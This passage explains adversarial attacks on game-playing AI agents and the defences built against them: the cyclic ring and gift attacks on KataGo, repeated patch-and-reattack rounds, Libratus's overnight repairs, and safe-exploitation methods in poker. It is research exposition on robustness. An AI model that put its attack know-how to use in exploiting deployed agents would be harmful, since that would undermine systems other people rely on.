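The researchers tested the trained adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Gleave and colleagues say that even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against either program.

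People adapted the attack more successfully. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other players used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The project website also lists a win against Golaxy. In the online discussion where Wu explained his theory, the researchers reported that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili had apparently repeated the nine-stone wins against several versions of KataGo. Wu set up test positions in Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three programs badly misjudged the rings.

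These programs had trained separately and did not share a network. An opponent can therefore find a weakness in one frozen agent and use it against another they have never played, if both learned in similar ways.

### What Go players had already noticed

Wang and colleagues write that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and analyse games. Several of these users had seen parts of the weakness.

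In KataGo's first year, the trading firm Jane Street published *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about the project. It listed large-scale fights and blind spots for unusual shapes as "known weaknesses" of superhuman Go programs, and said that people could sometimes outdo the programs in such situations. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player reported that Leela Zero failed to recognize the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even with 10,000 playouts.

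Another player found a similar mistake by hand in *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021). KataGo had resigned a game against itself soon after missing a chance to kill a large group. When the player put the position into KataGo's analysis mode, KataGo still estimated that White was 30 to 50 points ahead, and the estimate changed only after the player had played the line out to the end. Wu replied that search is surprisingly limited in correcting a network's wrong initial evaluation. He suggested adding positions from the game to KataGo's training.

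The closest match came from Wu, who wrote as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go* that he had tested ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and that both "had tons of trouble with cyclic groups". Go players call a group that loops back on itself a *two-headed dragon*. According to Wu, the adversary was new because somebody had automated a program to play for these positions.

At least one expert knew about the misreading, but apparently nobody knew that an opponent could produce it on demand. Wang and colleagues say the same, and add that they had not heard of the problem with rings until after training the adversary.

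The attack is hard to discover from ordinary play. Wu says a notable ring appears in top professional games only once every few years. Someone who saw KataGo blunder with a ring would have little reason to think they could cause the mistake again. To find out, they would have to play inferior Go for a hundred moves or more, while KataGo's estimate showed them losing, and trust that they would capture the ring at the end.

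Partway through training, the adversary relied on a cruder attack. It crowded one of KataGo's large groups until the group ran out of liberties, using stones that KataGo could have captured. This worked consistently against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary then moved on to rings, and needed about as much training again before it could beat opponents that searched. Without weaker opponents to practise on, it might have abandoned this approach.

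Public use is also weaker evidence of safety when most users have no reason to look for an exploit. Visitors to the 2017 Dota 2 trial were looking for tricks and soon found some. During KataGo's three years of public use, most users wanted to improve at Go, and a plan that works only against computers would not have helped them.

### The cost of finding it and the cost of using it

The researchers needed a copy of KataGo that they could query in any position, a series of weaker networks, and a lot of computing to discover the attack. Their strongest adversary trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days (about six years) on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. It played about a million games, some 140 times as many as all the teams in the OpenAI Five Arena combined. A less reliable version would have taken less computing, since the adversary was already winning 65% of its games against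 patched KataGo with 4,096 visits after about 750 processor-days.

To beat the bot on KGS, Pelrine needed the adversary's game records, which the researchers have published, and enough skill at Go to apply them. He had no access to the bot's weights or move probabilities and had not played it many times. The forum players also worked from published games.

Keeping an agent's network private gives limited protection, since an attacker can search for weaknesses in a similar public program and try them on the private one. Weaknesses are also difficult to fix, even once people understand them. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but new adversaries learned to beat the retrained versions too.

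## Repairing an agent between sessions

Each network that KataGo's developers release is frozen, but they keep releasing new ones. Patching an agent replaces one frozen policy with another, so a repaired agent is a sequence of frozen policies. Call them π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and suppose the agent plays *N*ₖ games with policy πₖ, whose exploitability is εₖ. The earlier bound holds for each version separately, so

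expected total ≥ sum over *k* of *N*ₖ(*v\** − εₖ).

Opponents who knew the best response to each version from its first game could push the agent down to this total. Against such opponents, a patch would help only if it lowered the agent's exploitability. The patch to the 40/30/30 rock-paper-scissors player didn't, because opponents could switch from paper to scissors and win the same 0.1 a round. In a larger game, though, opponents have to find each new weakness before they can win anything from it.

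### Repair time and search time

The value of a patch therefore depends on how long the repair takes compared with how long opponents take to find an exploit. Suppose an exploit wins 0.5 units per game. Opponents need 900 games to find it, and the agent then plays another 100 games before its developers install a patch. Apart from the exploit, the two sides break even on average. The table shows what the agent loses over 10,000 games.

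| Case | Exploits found | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 4,550 |
| Repair, and opponents find nothing else | 1 | 50 |
| Repair, and each new exploit takes 900 games to find | 10 | 500 |
| Repair, and each later exploit takes only 100 games to find | 46 | 2,300 |

Without a repair, the agent loses 0.5 units in each of the 9,100 games after the discovery. With repairs, it loses 50 units to each exploit, so its total loss depends on how many exploits the opponents find. In the last case, the first exploit takes up 1,000 games, and the other 9,000 are enough for 45 more at 200 games each.

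If opponents need *F* games to find an exploit worth *c* units per game, and the repair takes *R* games, the long-run loss per game is

*c* × *R* / (*F* + *R*).

That is 0.05 units when *F* is 900 and 0.25 when *F* is 100. Faster repairs help most when opponents learn quickly. If the developers in the last case could install each patch after 10 games instead of 100, the loss would fall from 2,300 units to 415.

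Developers need days to make a patch, however, and the number of games in a day depends on how popular the agent is. If a patch takes a week, an agent that plays 100 games in that time loses 50 units, while one that plays 10,000 games against people who all know the exploit loses 5,000.

The model also assumes that the developers notice the exploit at once, that the patch works, and that it doesn't reopen an old weakness. Noticing the exploit can be the hardest part, because developers who look only at results have the same statistical problem as an opponent trying to confirm an exploit. In no-limit poker, even a large leak can take more than 100,000 hands to show up.

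### Chess programs that lost the same game twice

Chess programs of the 1990s played their first moves from an *opening book*, a stored collection of opening lines, and began to search only when the book ran out. Ban (1998) explains in a forum post, *What to do against a learner*, that programs were more or less deterministic once they left the book, especially if the time limits were fixed. Someone who had beaten a program could therefore often win the same game again by repeating the same moves.

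Hyatt (1999) describes how people exploited Crafty, his own program, which played over 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers. They looked for a weak line that Crafty followed repeatedly and played it until they found a way to win. Then they replayed the winning game many times. At first, Hyatt edited Crafty's opening book by hand whenever he noticed such a line, so an opponent could keep winning until then.

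He then automated the repair, a technique that chess programmers call *book learning*. According to his account, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Book Learning*, Crafty never again plays the last book move of a game it lost. It also marks down the moves leading up to that one, so that it soon leaves the bad line earlier. Crafty can also adjust the book before a game ends. It records its evaluations for the first ten moves after the book ends, checks whether its position is improving or getting worse, and changes the book accordingly.

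In the model's terms, Hyatt cut the repair time to a single game. Because the program changed after every game without his help, it also came close to online adaptation. He called the method very effective, but it steers the program away from a lost game without necessarily correcting the mistake that lost it. Ban points out that the move a learning program changes is usually not the losing move, and may not be a bad one. The opponent can look for another way into a similar position.

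According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Marty Hirsch, who wrote the program MChess Pro, argued that a program narrows its opening book if it responds to unsuccessful book moves only by playing them less often. The narrower book may suit the program against one opponent but worsen its results against others.

Ban thought that most programs needed only variety, not learning. He advised changing the weights in the program's evaluation slightly before each move, for example those for mobility or control of the centre. He expected this to have hardly any effect on strength while almost guaranteeing a different move at least once in every six. The program would also track the probability of reaching its current position from the book, and add randomness only when that probability was too high. A memorised win is worth a lot to an opponent who can bring about the same position in half of their games,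 but hardly worth remembering if the position comes up once in 1,000 games.

A program that follows Ban's advice still has a fixed policy. The advice protects it against memorised games, but Ban warned that it would not help against an opponent who understood and could exploit a general weakness, such as poor endgame play. He thought computer opponents were a long way from doing this. Kellin Pelrine's ring attack on KataGo exploited a general weakness of this kind.

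### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, a no-limit poker program, combined randomised play with repairs between sessions. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player game (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou). In the evenings the four compared notes and looked for weaknesses to test the next day, even though they were competing with each other for part of the $200,000 prize money.

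Opponents looking for a weakness in Brown and Sandholm's Libratus had the best chance of finding one early in the hand. In the first two of the four betting rounds, Libratus normally followed a precomputed strategy, the *blueprint*, and rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in it. From the third round on, it calculated a response to the actual bet. The blueprint included many early bet sizes, so the rounding errors were small, but a professional who found a poorly covered size could exploit it in hand after hand.

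Libratus therefore had a component that Brown and Sandholm call the *self-improver*, which worked in the background during the match:

1. At the end of each day, it counted the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used, taken together.
2. It chose three sizes, favouring those that were common and far from any size in the blueprint.
3. Overnight, it computed a new equilibrium strategy for the play that follows each of those bets.
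4. By morning, it added the new strategies to the blueprint if the calculations had settled down well enough.

The available computers could typically fix three holes in 24 hours, so Libratus could have added at most 57 bet sizes over the 19 nights of the match.

The self-improver didn't check whether a bet size was winning money, and a day's results could not have shown this. Brown and Sandholm report a P value of 0.0002 for the whole match, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game. A single day had about 6,000 hands, so its standard error was around 180 mbb/game, larger than almost any leak the professionals might have found. By comparison, bet sizes are easy to count. If strong players keep choosing an unusual bet, they probably think it works, so the program can treat its response to that bet as a likely weakness before the results confirm it.

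#### Why the repairs worked against everyone

Brown and Sandholm could have used the same records to exploit the professionals. In the earlier example, the pot holds $100 and the opponent bets $150, a size missing from the solved game. If the professionals bluffed too often with this bet, the agent would profit most by calling every time. But another player could then bet $150 only with winning hands and win $150 from the agent each time.

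Libratus instead computed an equilibrium response, which in this example means calling 40% of the time. A bluff then breaks even on average, and a winning hand collects an average of $60, no matter who is betting or how often they bluff. The professionals' play determined which holes Libratus repaired first, but the repairs were equally sound against people who had never played it. Brown and Sandholm therefore call such fixes universal, and contrast them with opponent modelling, in which a program tries to exploit an opponent's mistakes and usually becomes exploitable itself.

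Libratus's overnight calculation normally let the simulated opponent choose a default bet size as well as the new one. Without the default, the solution would assume that the opponent always bets the new size, and a real opponent who chose between several sizes might hold quite different hands when making that bet. Libratus also computed some strategies in this riskier way, but it used them only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time.

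Libratus also made the professionals' search harder by varying the bets they faced, a method that recalls Ban's advice and needs no memory of earlier hands. When it began recalculating its strategy in the later part of a hand, it raised or lowered all its planned bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%.

#### What the result can and cannot show

Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and beat each of the four professionals. Working together for 20 days, the four did not find enough weaknesses quickly enough to beat an agent that repaired itself every night.

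The match does not show how Libratus would have done without repairs. Every version the professionals faced after the first night could include repairs, so there was no unrepaired copy for comparison. The blueprint and the recalculation might have been enough to win by themselves, or the professionals might have caught up with an unrepaired program in the second week. Day-by-day results could not settle this because, as Brown and Sandholm note, both the humans and the program adapted during the match.

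Libratus's developers tested other parts of the program separately, in matches against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 15. With the full recalculation method, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of error of 28. This is good evidence that recalculation helps, but they report no similar test of the self-improver. They could have tested it by having the professionals play some hands against a frozen copy of Libratus and others against the repaired version, without telling them which was which.

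### Adding an item to the Dota 2 bot's training

OpenAI repaired its one-on-one Dota 2 bot during the 2017 International. On the Monday, the bot won two of three games against the professional player Pajkatt. He won the other by buying a *magic wand*, an item that restores health, much earlier than players normally do. He lured the bot into a fight it appeared to be winning, then healed himself. OpenAI says the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played anyone with an early wand.

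This happened because OpenAI had trained the bot against copies of itself that could buy only a few dozen combinations of items from an approved list. OpenAI added Pajkatt's combination to the list and continued training. Once some of the copies could buy the wand, the others had a chance to learn how to play against it, so nobody had to program a response.

One observation hints that the repair worked. On the Thursday, Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast its raze spell from where its opponent couldn't see it. A wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, so spells cast out of sight leave it with fewer charges. OpenAI's developers had not known about this rule. But they report no game where anyone tried Pajkatt's trick again on the new version.

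Retraining also caused a problem. On Wednesday, three hours before a match against the professional Arteezy, the newest bot was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. It had learned to bait its own copies into attacking, and further self-play eventually taught the copies not to fall for it. In the meantime, the developers combined two versions, using Monday's bot for the first wave of creeps and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived, and the combined bot beat him 10–0.

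Sumail's games allow a small comparison of the kind missing for Libratus. He lost 6–0 to Thursday's bot, then won two of three games against Wednesday's. The newer bot had trained for another day and had a better routine for blocking creeps, so the comparison measures general progress more than the repair of one exploit. Nine games is also a very small sample, and Sumail had just practiced for six games against the newer bot when he faced the older one.

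OpenAI thought it could fix creep pulling and the other exploits from the public trial in much the same way. It did not think this would be enough for the five-against-five game, where the agent would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen. Developers can add a situation to the training only after somebody has thought of it, usually an opponent who has already won with it.

### Training KataGo on rings

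KataGo's developers tried a similar repair for the ring weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, in December 2022 they began running some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions that resembled the cyclic attack, so that KataGo played both sides of a fight over a ring. Several of the researchers behind the original attack tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025).

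At first only 0.08% of the training games started from such positions. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more kinds of ring that the program misplayed. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that, with this training, the network KataGo released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) even without search. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

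The researchers then let the adversary train against the repaired network, and the adversary started winning again. This happened three times. In the table, the earlier attack is the original adversary for the first two networks and the attack that had worked in December 2023 for the third. Training compute is again in V100 processor-days.

| KataGo network | Earlier attack won | Renewed attack won | Extra training (processor-days) |
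|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5.9% (no search) | 47% (4,096 visits) | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits), 27% (65,536) | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% (4,096 visits), 56% (65,536) | 293 |

Including the training each adversary inherited from its predecessors, the three attacks took 13%, 13% and 9% of the compute that KataGo's developers used to train the network under attack. A human expert could also carry out these newer attacks.

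All three were variations on the ring. The December 2023 adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which suggests that the repair had left it fewer ways to win. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, also concludes that the attacks had become harder to carry out but KataGo's defences were still incomplete.

#### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the adversary, from before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. After about 1,700 more processor-days, it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. They estimate that this network becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

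The adversary had found an attack called the *gift attack*. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but most versions of Go have a *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and the recapture would do that here. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

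The mistake is hard to explain. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without superko, giving away the stones would gain nothing. KataGo's developer later found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness probably predated the repair for rings and had gone unnoticed.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary, which had been winning 91% of its games, won none of 200, and the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. The repair took about three months, and the renewed ring attack on the May network then took 293 processor-days, or about a month on ten processors.

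### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly wanted a strong Go program and devoted only a tiny part of its training to attacks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a more thorough defence. They started with the 2022 network as the defender against the original adversary. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat it.

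The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary. The other 82% were self-play, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go. It still got weaker, and the 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both sides searched 4,096 positions per move.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, as long as it could search. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games stayed in its training data. The repairs did not reopen old weaknesses, whereas reverting the rock-paper-scissors patch might have.

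But each new adversary found another version of the ring. The final defender won about 97% of its training games against the eighth adversary. After a further 1,005 processor-days of training, the ninth adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Including the training it inherited, this adversary used 26% as much computing as the defender.

These attacks are all the same to a human player. The adversary always has a small group inside the ring, and the defender can nearly always survive by capturing that group first. Someone who has learned this against one adversary can beat the rest. The networks apparently learned to deal with particular arrangements of stones, so a moderately different arrangement could make them fail again.

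Tseng and colleagues also tested the final defender against an early adversary from before the discovery of rings, which they trained without access to any of the intermediate defenders. It also found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and its progress had stalled. The ninth adversary won 59% at the same setting, so a developer who had run only the test with the early adversary might have wrongly concluded that the defender was nearly safe with enough search.

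### A different kind of network

The remaining defence was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind from scratch through self-play.

It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games without further training. That rate is low, but the adversary is so weak that it could hardly have won any of those games through ordinary play.

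After 409 more processor-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes more from self-play than from the network's design, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

### Whether later attacks became cheaper

In the repair-time model, the agent's losses depend heavily on whether later exploits are easier to find. They seem to have been easier to find for KataGo's own networks. The original adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train, and the renewed attacks took a further 1,155, 1,098 and 293. This looks like the case in which the agent loses 2,300 units instead of 500.

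The fall is partly due to how the researchers trained their adversaries. Each new adversary began with what an earlier one had learned, and Tseng and colleagues think the December 2023 attack was slow because of its long training schedule and some bad luck. They don't think the May 2024 network was easier to beat. But real attackers can also start from earlier attacks, so they would need less training too, even if the repaired network is no weaker.

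The attacks in the nine-round experiment took 238, 439, 273, 1,195, 862, 304, 491, 308 and 1,005 processor-days. All took less compute than the original attack, but they did not show the same steady decline. The figures are hard to compare because the researchers stopped training some adversaries early, when those adversaries could beat the defender only at low search.

In the same experiment, repairing weaknesses took much less computing power than finding them. All nine rounds of defence together took 282 processor-days, and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who kept searching for new weaknesses and repairing them might stay ahead of opponents with less computing power. If the developer stops, the last version is an ordinary frozen policy, and opponents have unlimited time to find its next weakness. The ninth adversary had this advantage because nobody trained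 a defender against it.

KataGo's repairs reduced its losses to adversaries. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary gained about 0.95 per game, out of a possible 1, against the unpatched 2022 network. The renewed attack on the May 2024 network won 75% of its games, a gain of 0.5 per game. That is still far more than any opponent should be able to win from a program much stronger than the best humans.

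Tseng and colleagues suggest two improvements. More efficient methods of finding attacks would let developers train against many more of them. Alternatively, a better learning method might let a program generalize from a few examples, as human players do.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's developers have since changed the network's design themselves. The public training run, which volunteers support with their own computers, was still going in November 2026 and had produced more than 106 million training games. According to KataGo's training site, the developers released the first version to support transformers in July 2026 and began using transformers for self-play in late August. They describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and think fixing some training problems could improve them further.

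The ratings on the site come from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal an exploit that none of those networks plays. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against the transformers. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the new design alone fixes the ring weakness. But their transformer was a much weaker program that had never trained on ring positions, whereas KataGo's training run had included them for years before the switch to transformers.

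## Agents that adapt while they play

KataGo's developers took about three months to train their program against the gift attack, but an agent that adapts online can stop repeating a losing pattern before anyone works out what is wrong. It can also win more from weak opponents. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007) gives an idea of how much more in limit hold'em. A near-equilibrium program won 93 mbb/game from a weak program called Attack60, while a strategy built specifically to beat Attack60 won 2,170.

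The specialised strategy did badly against every other opponent. It lost 701 mbb/game to Attack80, which is closely related to the opponent it was meant to exploit, and 620 to the near-equilibrium program. An adaptive agent can therefore lose heavily if it misjudges its opponent, and some opponents will try to mislead it.

### Beating the rule by which an agent adapts

The simplest way to adapt is to count the opponent's past actions. According to *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023), agents typically model an opponent by how often they have seen each action, and play a best response to those frequencies. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent might always throw whatever beats its opponent's most frequent past throw, or the more recent one if two are tied. Against the 40/30/30 player, this agent soon settles on paper and wins about 90 units over 1,000 rounds.

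Someone who knows the rule can win every round from the second onwards by repeating the cycle rock, scissors, paper. The latest throw is always the most frequent, or tied for it, so the agent always counters that throw, as Copybot did, and loses to the next one in the cycle. No opponent can exploit a frozen uniform player this way.

*Nonparametric Strategy Test* suggests playing the equilibrium strategy for an initial period and switching only if the opponent's record shows a clear weakness. This stops the agent from reacting to noise, but an opponent can fake a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can throw rock a hundred times against a uniformly random agent, lose nothing on average, and then throw scissors once the agent switches to paper.

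### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise between an equilibrium strategy and a best response. The agent needs a model of its opponent and a number *p* that expresses how far it trusts the model. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the modified game as two copies of the original, with a random draw that only the opponent sees deciding which copy is played. The agent's equilibrium strategy for the modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

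Solving the modified game for a correct model of the 40/30/30 player gives three possible responses.

| *p* | Agent's response | Won per round from the 40/30/30 player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | A third of each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.83 to 0.95 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.95 | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

An agent could also win 0.067 a round by throwing paper in two thirds of rounds, chosen at random, and playing uniformly in the rest. But its exploitability would be 0.67, twice that of the restricted response. This illustrates the theorem in Johanson's thesis that no strategy wins more from the modelled opponent than a restricted Nash response does unless it is also more exploitable.

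The value of *p* also limits the risk. Let *G* be the agent's gain over the game value against the model, and *E* its exploitability. The agent could have guaranteed the game value in the modified game by playing its ordinary equilibrium strategy, so its solution must do at least as well:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*E* ≥ 0, and therefore *E* ≤ *pG* / (1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, the agent's exploitability cannot exceed its gain against the model. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate version in Leduc poker and found that exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. But against nearly optimal opponents, the approximation could make exploitability exceed the gain.

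*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses restricted responses during play. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and adds a bias to its opponent model only when the evidence is too strong to be chance. Before playing a new response, the agent calculates how exploitable that response is and rejects it if the result exceeds a budget (0.15 chips per hand in Leduc). A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget.

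Li and Huang also tested their agent against opponents who adapt back. One recalculated its best response every time the agent changed strategy. With a budget, the agent's expected loss on the worst hand was 0.063 chips. Without one, it lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent pretended to have a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

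The protection makes the agent slow and cautious. Against 24 biased opponents, it was winning 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800 hands, compared with 1.169 for a best response computed from each opponent's exact strategy. Small biases spread over many decisions were particularly hard to confirm. In a separate test with twelve opponents with such biases, the agent began exploiting only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

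### Safe exploitation

A budget of 0.15 chips per hand still lets an opponent win up to 0.15 on every hand, like a frozen policy with that exploitability. Ganzfried and Sandholm devised stricter algorithms. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that these never put the game value at risk and that they depend on *gifts*, mistakes by the opponent that even an equilibrium player profits from, such as folding a very strong hand.

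In one version, the agent keeps an account *k* of what the opponent has given away, starting at zero. In each game it may use any policy whose exploitability is at most *k*. If it plays πₜ and the opponent replies with σₜ, the account changes to

*k*ₜ₊₁ = *k*ₜ + *v*(πₜ, σₜ) − *v\**.

The policy's average result can't be more than *k*ₜ below the game value, so the account never becomes negative. After *N* games, the account equals the agent's total expected winnings minus *N* × *v\**, so those winnings are at least *N* × *v\** however the opponent has behaved. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the same idea as an ε-safe best response whose ε changes during play.

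Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw breaks even against a uniform player. To add one, suppose that a player who doesn't choose in time forfeits one unit. The agent estimates that its opponent throws rock too often, so it favors paper, which has an exploitability of 1.

| Round | Account before | Agent plays | Opponent | Agent's average result | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
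| 1 | 0 | Uniform | Throws rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Uniform | Forfeits | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper | Throws rock | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Paper | Throws scissors | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Paper | Throws scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Uniform | Throws scissors | 0 | 0 |

If the opponent was setting a trap, they have only won back the two units they gave away. If they really favoured rock, the agent would have kept winning.

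The account has to use average results, because a lucky win isn't a gift. Suppose the agent plays uniformly in the first round against an opponent who always throws scissors, so it wins one unit a third of the time. If it treated that win as a gift and threw paper in the next round, it would lose the unit. Its average total over the two rounds would be a loss of a third of a unit, which is below the game value. Poker makes the accounting harder, since an opponent who folds usually doesn't show their cards. To stay safe, the agent must assume the smallest gift consistent with what it saw.

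This method can also be too cautious. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a safe exploiter would keep choosing uniformly at random against someone who had thrown rock a thousand times in a row.

### No-regret learning

An agent's *regret* is how much more the best single choice would have won than the agent did, against the same opponent moves. An agent is a *no-regret learner* if its regret per game shrinks towards zero over a long series, whatever the opponent does. The learner in Freund and Schapire's proof of the minimax theorem is an example. Whatever the opponent's average play in a zero-sum game, at least one choice earns the game value *v\** or more against it. A learner with regret *R* after *N* games therefore averages at least *v\** − *R*/*N* per game.

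The usual algorithm, *multiplicative weights*, gives each choice a probability that grows or shrinks exponentially with its past results. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner sets its learning speed to suit the number of rounds, its expected regret over *N* rounds is at most √(2*N* ln 3). That is about 47 units over 1,000 rounds and 1,480 over a million. Even an opponent who knows the algorithm can't win more than this bound on average. Against the 40/30/30 player, always throwing paper would win about 100 units in 1,000 rounds, so the learner wins at least 53 on average.

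The counting agent also favours throws that would have done well in the past, but it switches from one throw to another when one count overtakes another. The learner changes its probabilities gradually and keeps randomising, so an opponent who can calculate those probabilities gains only a little each round.

### Teaching a learner outside zero-sum games

No-regret learning gives much weaker protection when one player's gain isn't the other's loss. In the game below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff first and the agent's second.

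| | Agent plays left | Agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In one game, the agent chooses left or right while the opponent chooses up or down, and up always gives the opponent one unit more than down. If they play only once, the opponent should play up and the agent should play left, and each gets 1. Over thousands of rounds, however, the opponent can play down at random slightly more than half the time. Right is then slightly better for the agent, and a no-regret learner will learn to play it. The opponent now averages almost 2.5 per round and the agent about 0.5. The agent has no regret, since left would have earned slightly less against the same moves. An agent that always played left would have earned about twice as much, because the opponent could not change its play and would do best to play up.

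The 2.5 is the opponent's *Stackelberg value*, the most they could get by committing to a strategy and letting the agent respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a strategic player can always get at least this value against a no-regret learner. If the learner has only two choices, as here, the strategic player can't get more. With more than two, they can sometimes get more from a *mean-based* learner, which relies on each choice's average past result. Roughly, the strategic player first plays so that one of the learner's choices builds up a good average, then changes their own play while that average is still the highest.

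Deng and colleagues also show that a stricter kind of learner, a *no-swap-regret* learner, prevents this extra gain. Such a learner would not have done noticeably better by replacing every instance of one choice with another. Its opponent gets at most the Stackelberg value. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the game value, so the opponent gains nothing by teaching the learner.

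The opponent still has to discover the right strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that they can do so through repeated play. In one family of games, this takes exponentially many rounds against mean-based learners but only polynomially many against no-swap-regret learners. No-swap-regret is the stricter guarantee and limits what a strategic opponent can gain, but it can make the opponent's best strategy much easier to find.

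### Polaris

In a few hundred hands of hold'em, a poker agent can learn which of several prepared strategies works best, but not a whole new strategy. Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, calls this *implicit modelling*. The agent estimates how much each strategy would win instead of reconstructing how its opponent plays. Its developers can spend weeks preparing the strategies. If each strategy has an exploitability of at most ε, the agent's expected loss relative to the game value is at most ε per hand, even if it always picks the wrong one.

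Johanson tested this with *UCB1*, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the average result of strategies it has seldom tried, then picks the strategy with the highest total. One team of strategies consisted of approximate best responses to four known programs, and the other of restricted Nash responses to the same four. In matches of 1,000 hands, the first team lost so much while trying unsuitable strategies that it did very poorly against three of the four programs. The restricted responses did about as well as a near-equilibrium program against those three and much better against the fourth. They also won the most from two programs they had not been designed to play against.

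Polaris, from the University of Alberta, was a collection of such strategies for two-player limit hold'em. In July 2007 it played four sessions against two professionals, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Each professional played 500 hands per session, and both tables used the same cards with the seats reversed to remove some of the luck. Johanson's account shows that Polaris adapted during play in only one session, though it is often described as adaptive.

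| Session | What Polaris played | Polaris's result (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One near-equilibrium strategy, "Mr. Pink" | +7 |
| 2 | One aggressive near-equilibrium strategy, "Mr. Orange" | +92.5 |
| 3 | A team of three strategies at each table, chosen by UCB1 | −82 |
| 4 | Mr. Pink | −57 |

For the third session, the developers used the previous day's hands to pick three promising strategies out of ten for each opponent. Against Laak they used a near-equilibrium strategy and two restricted Nash responses. Against Eslami they used Mr. Pink, Mr. Orange and another near-equilibrium strategy. UCB1 was supposed to update its choice of strategy after every hand, but because of a bug it learned and switched only after hands in which the players showed their cards. If several hands in a row ended in a fold, Polaris could be stuck with a poor strategy. The developers had not fixed the bug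 by the evening, which was one reason they used Mr. Pink alone in the last session.

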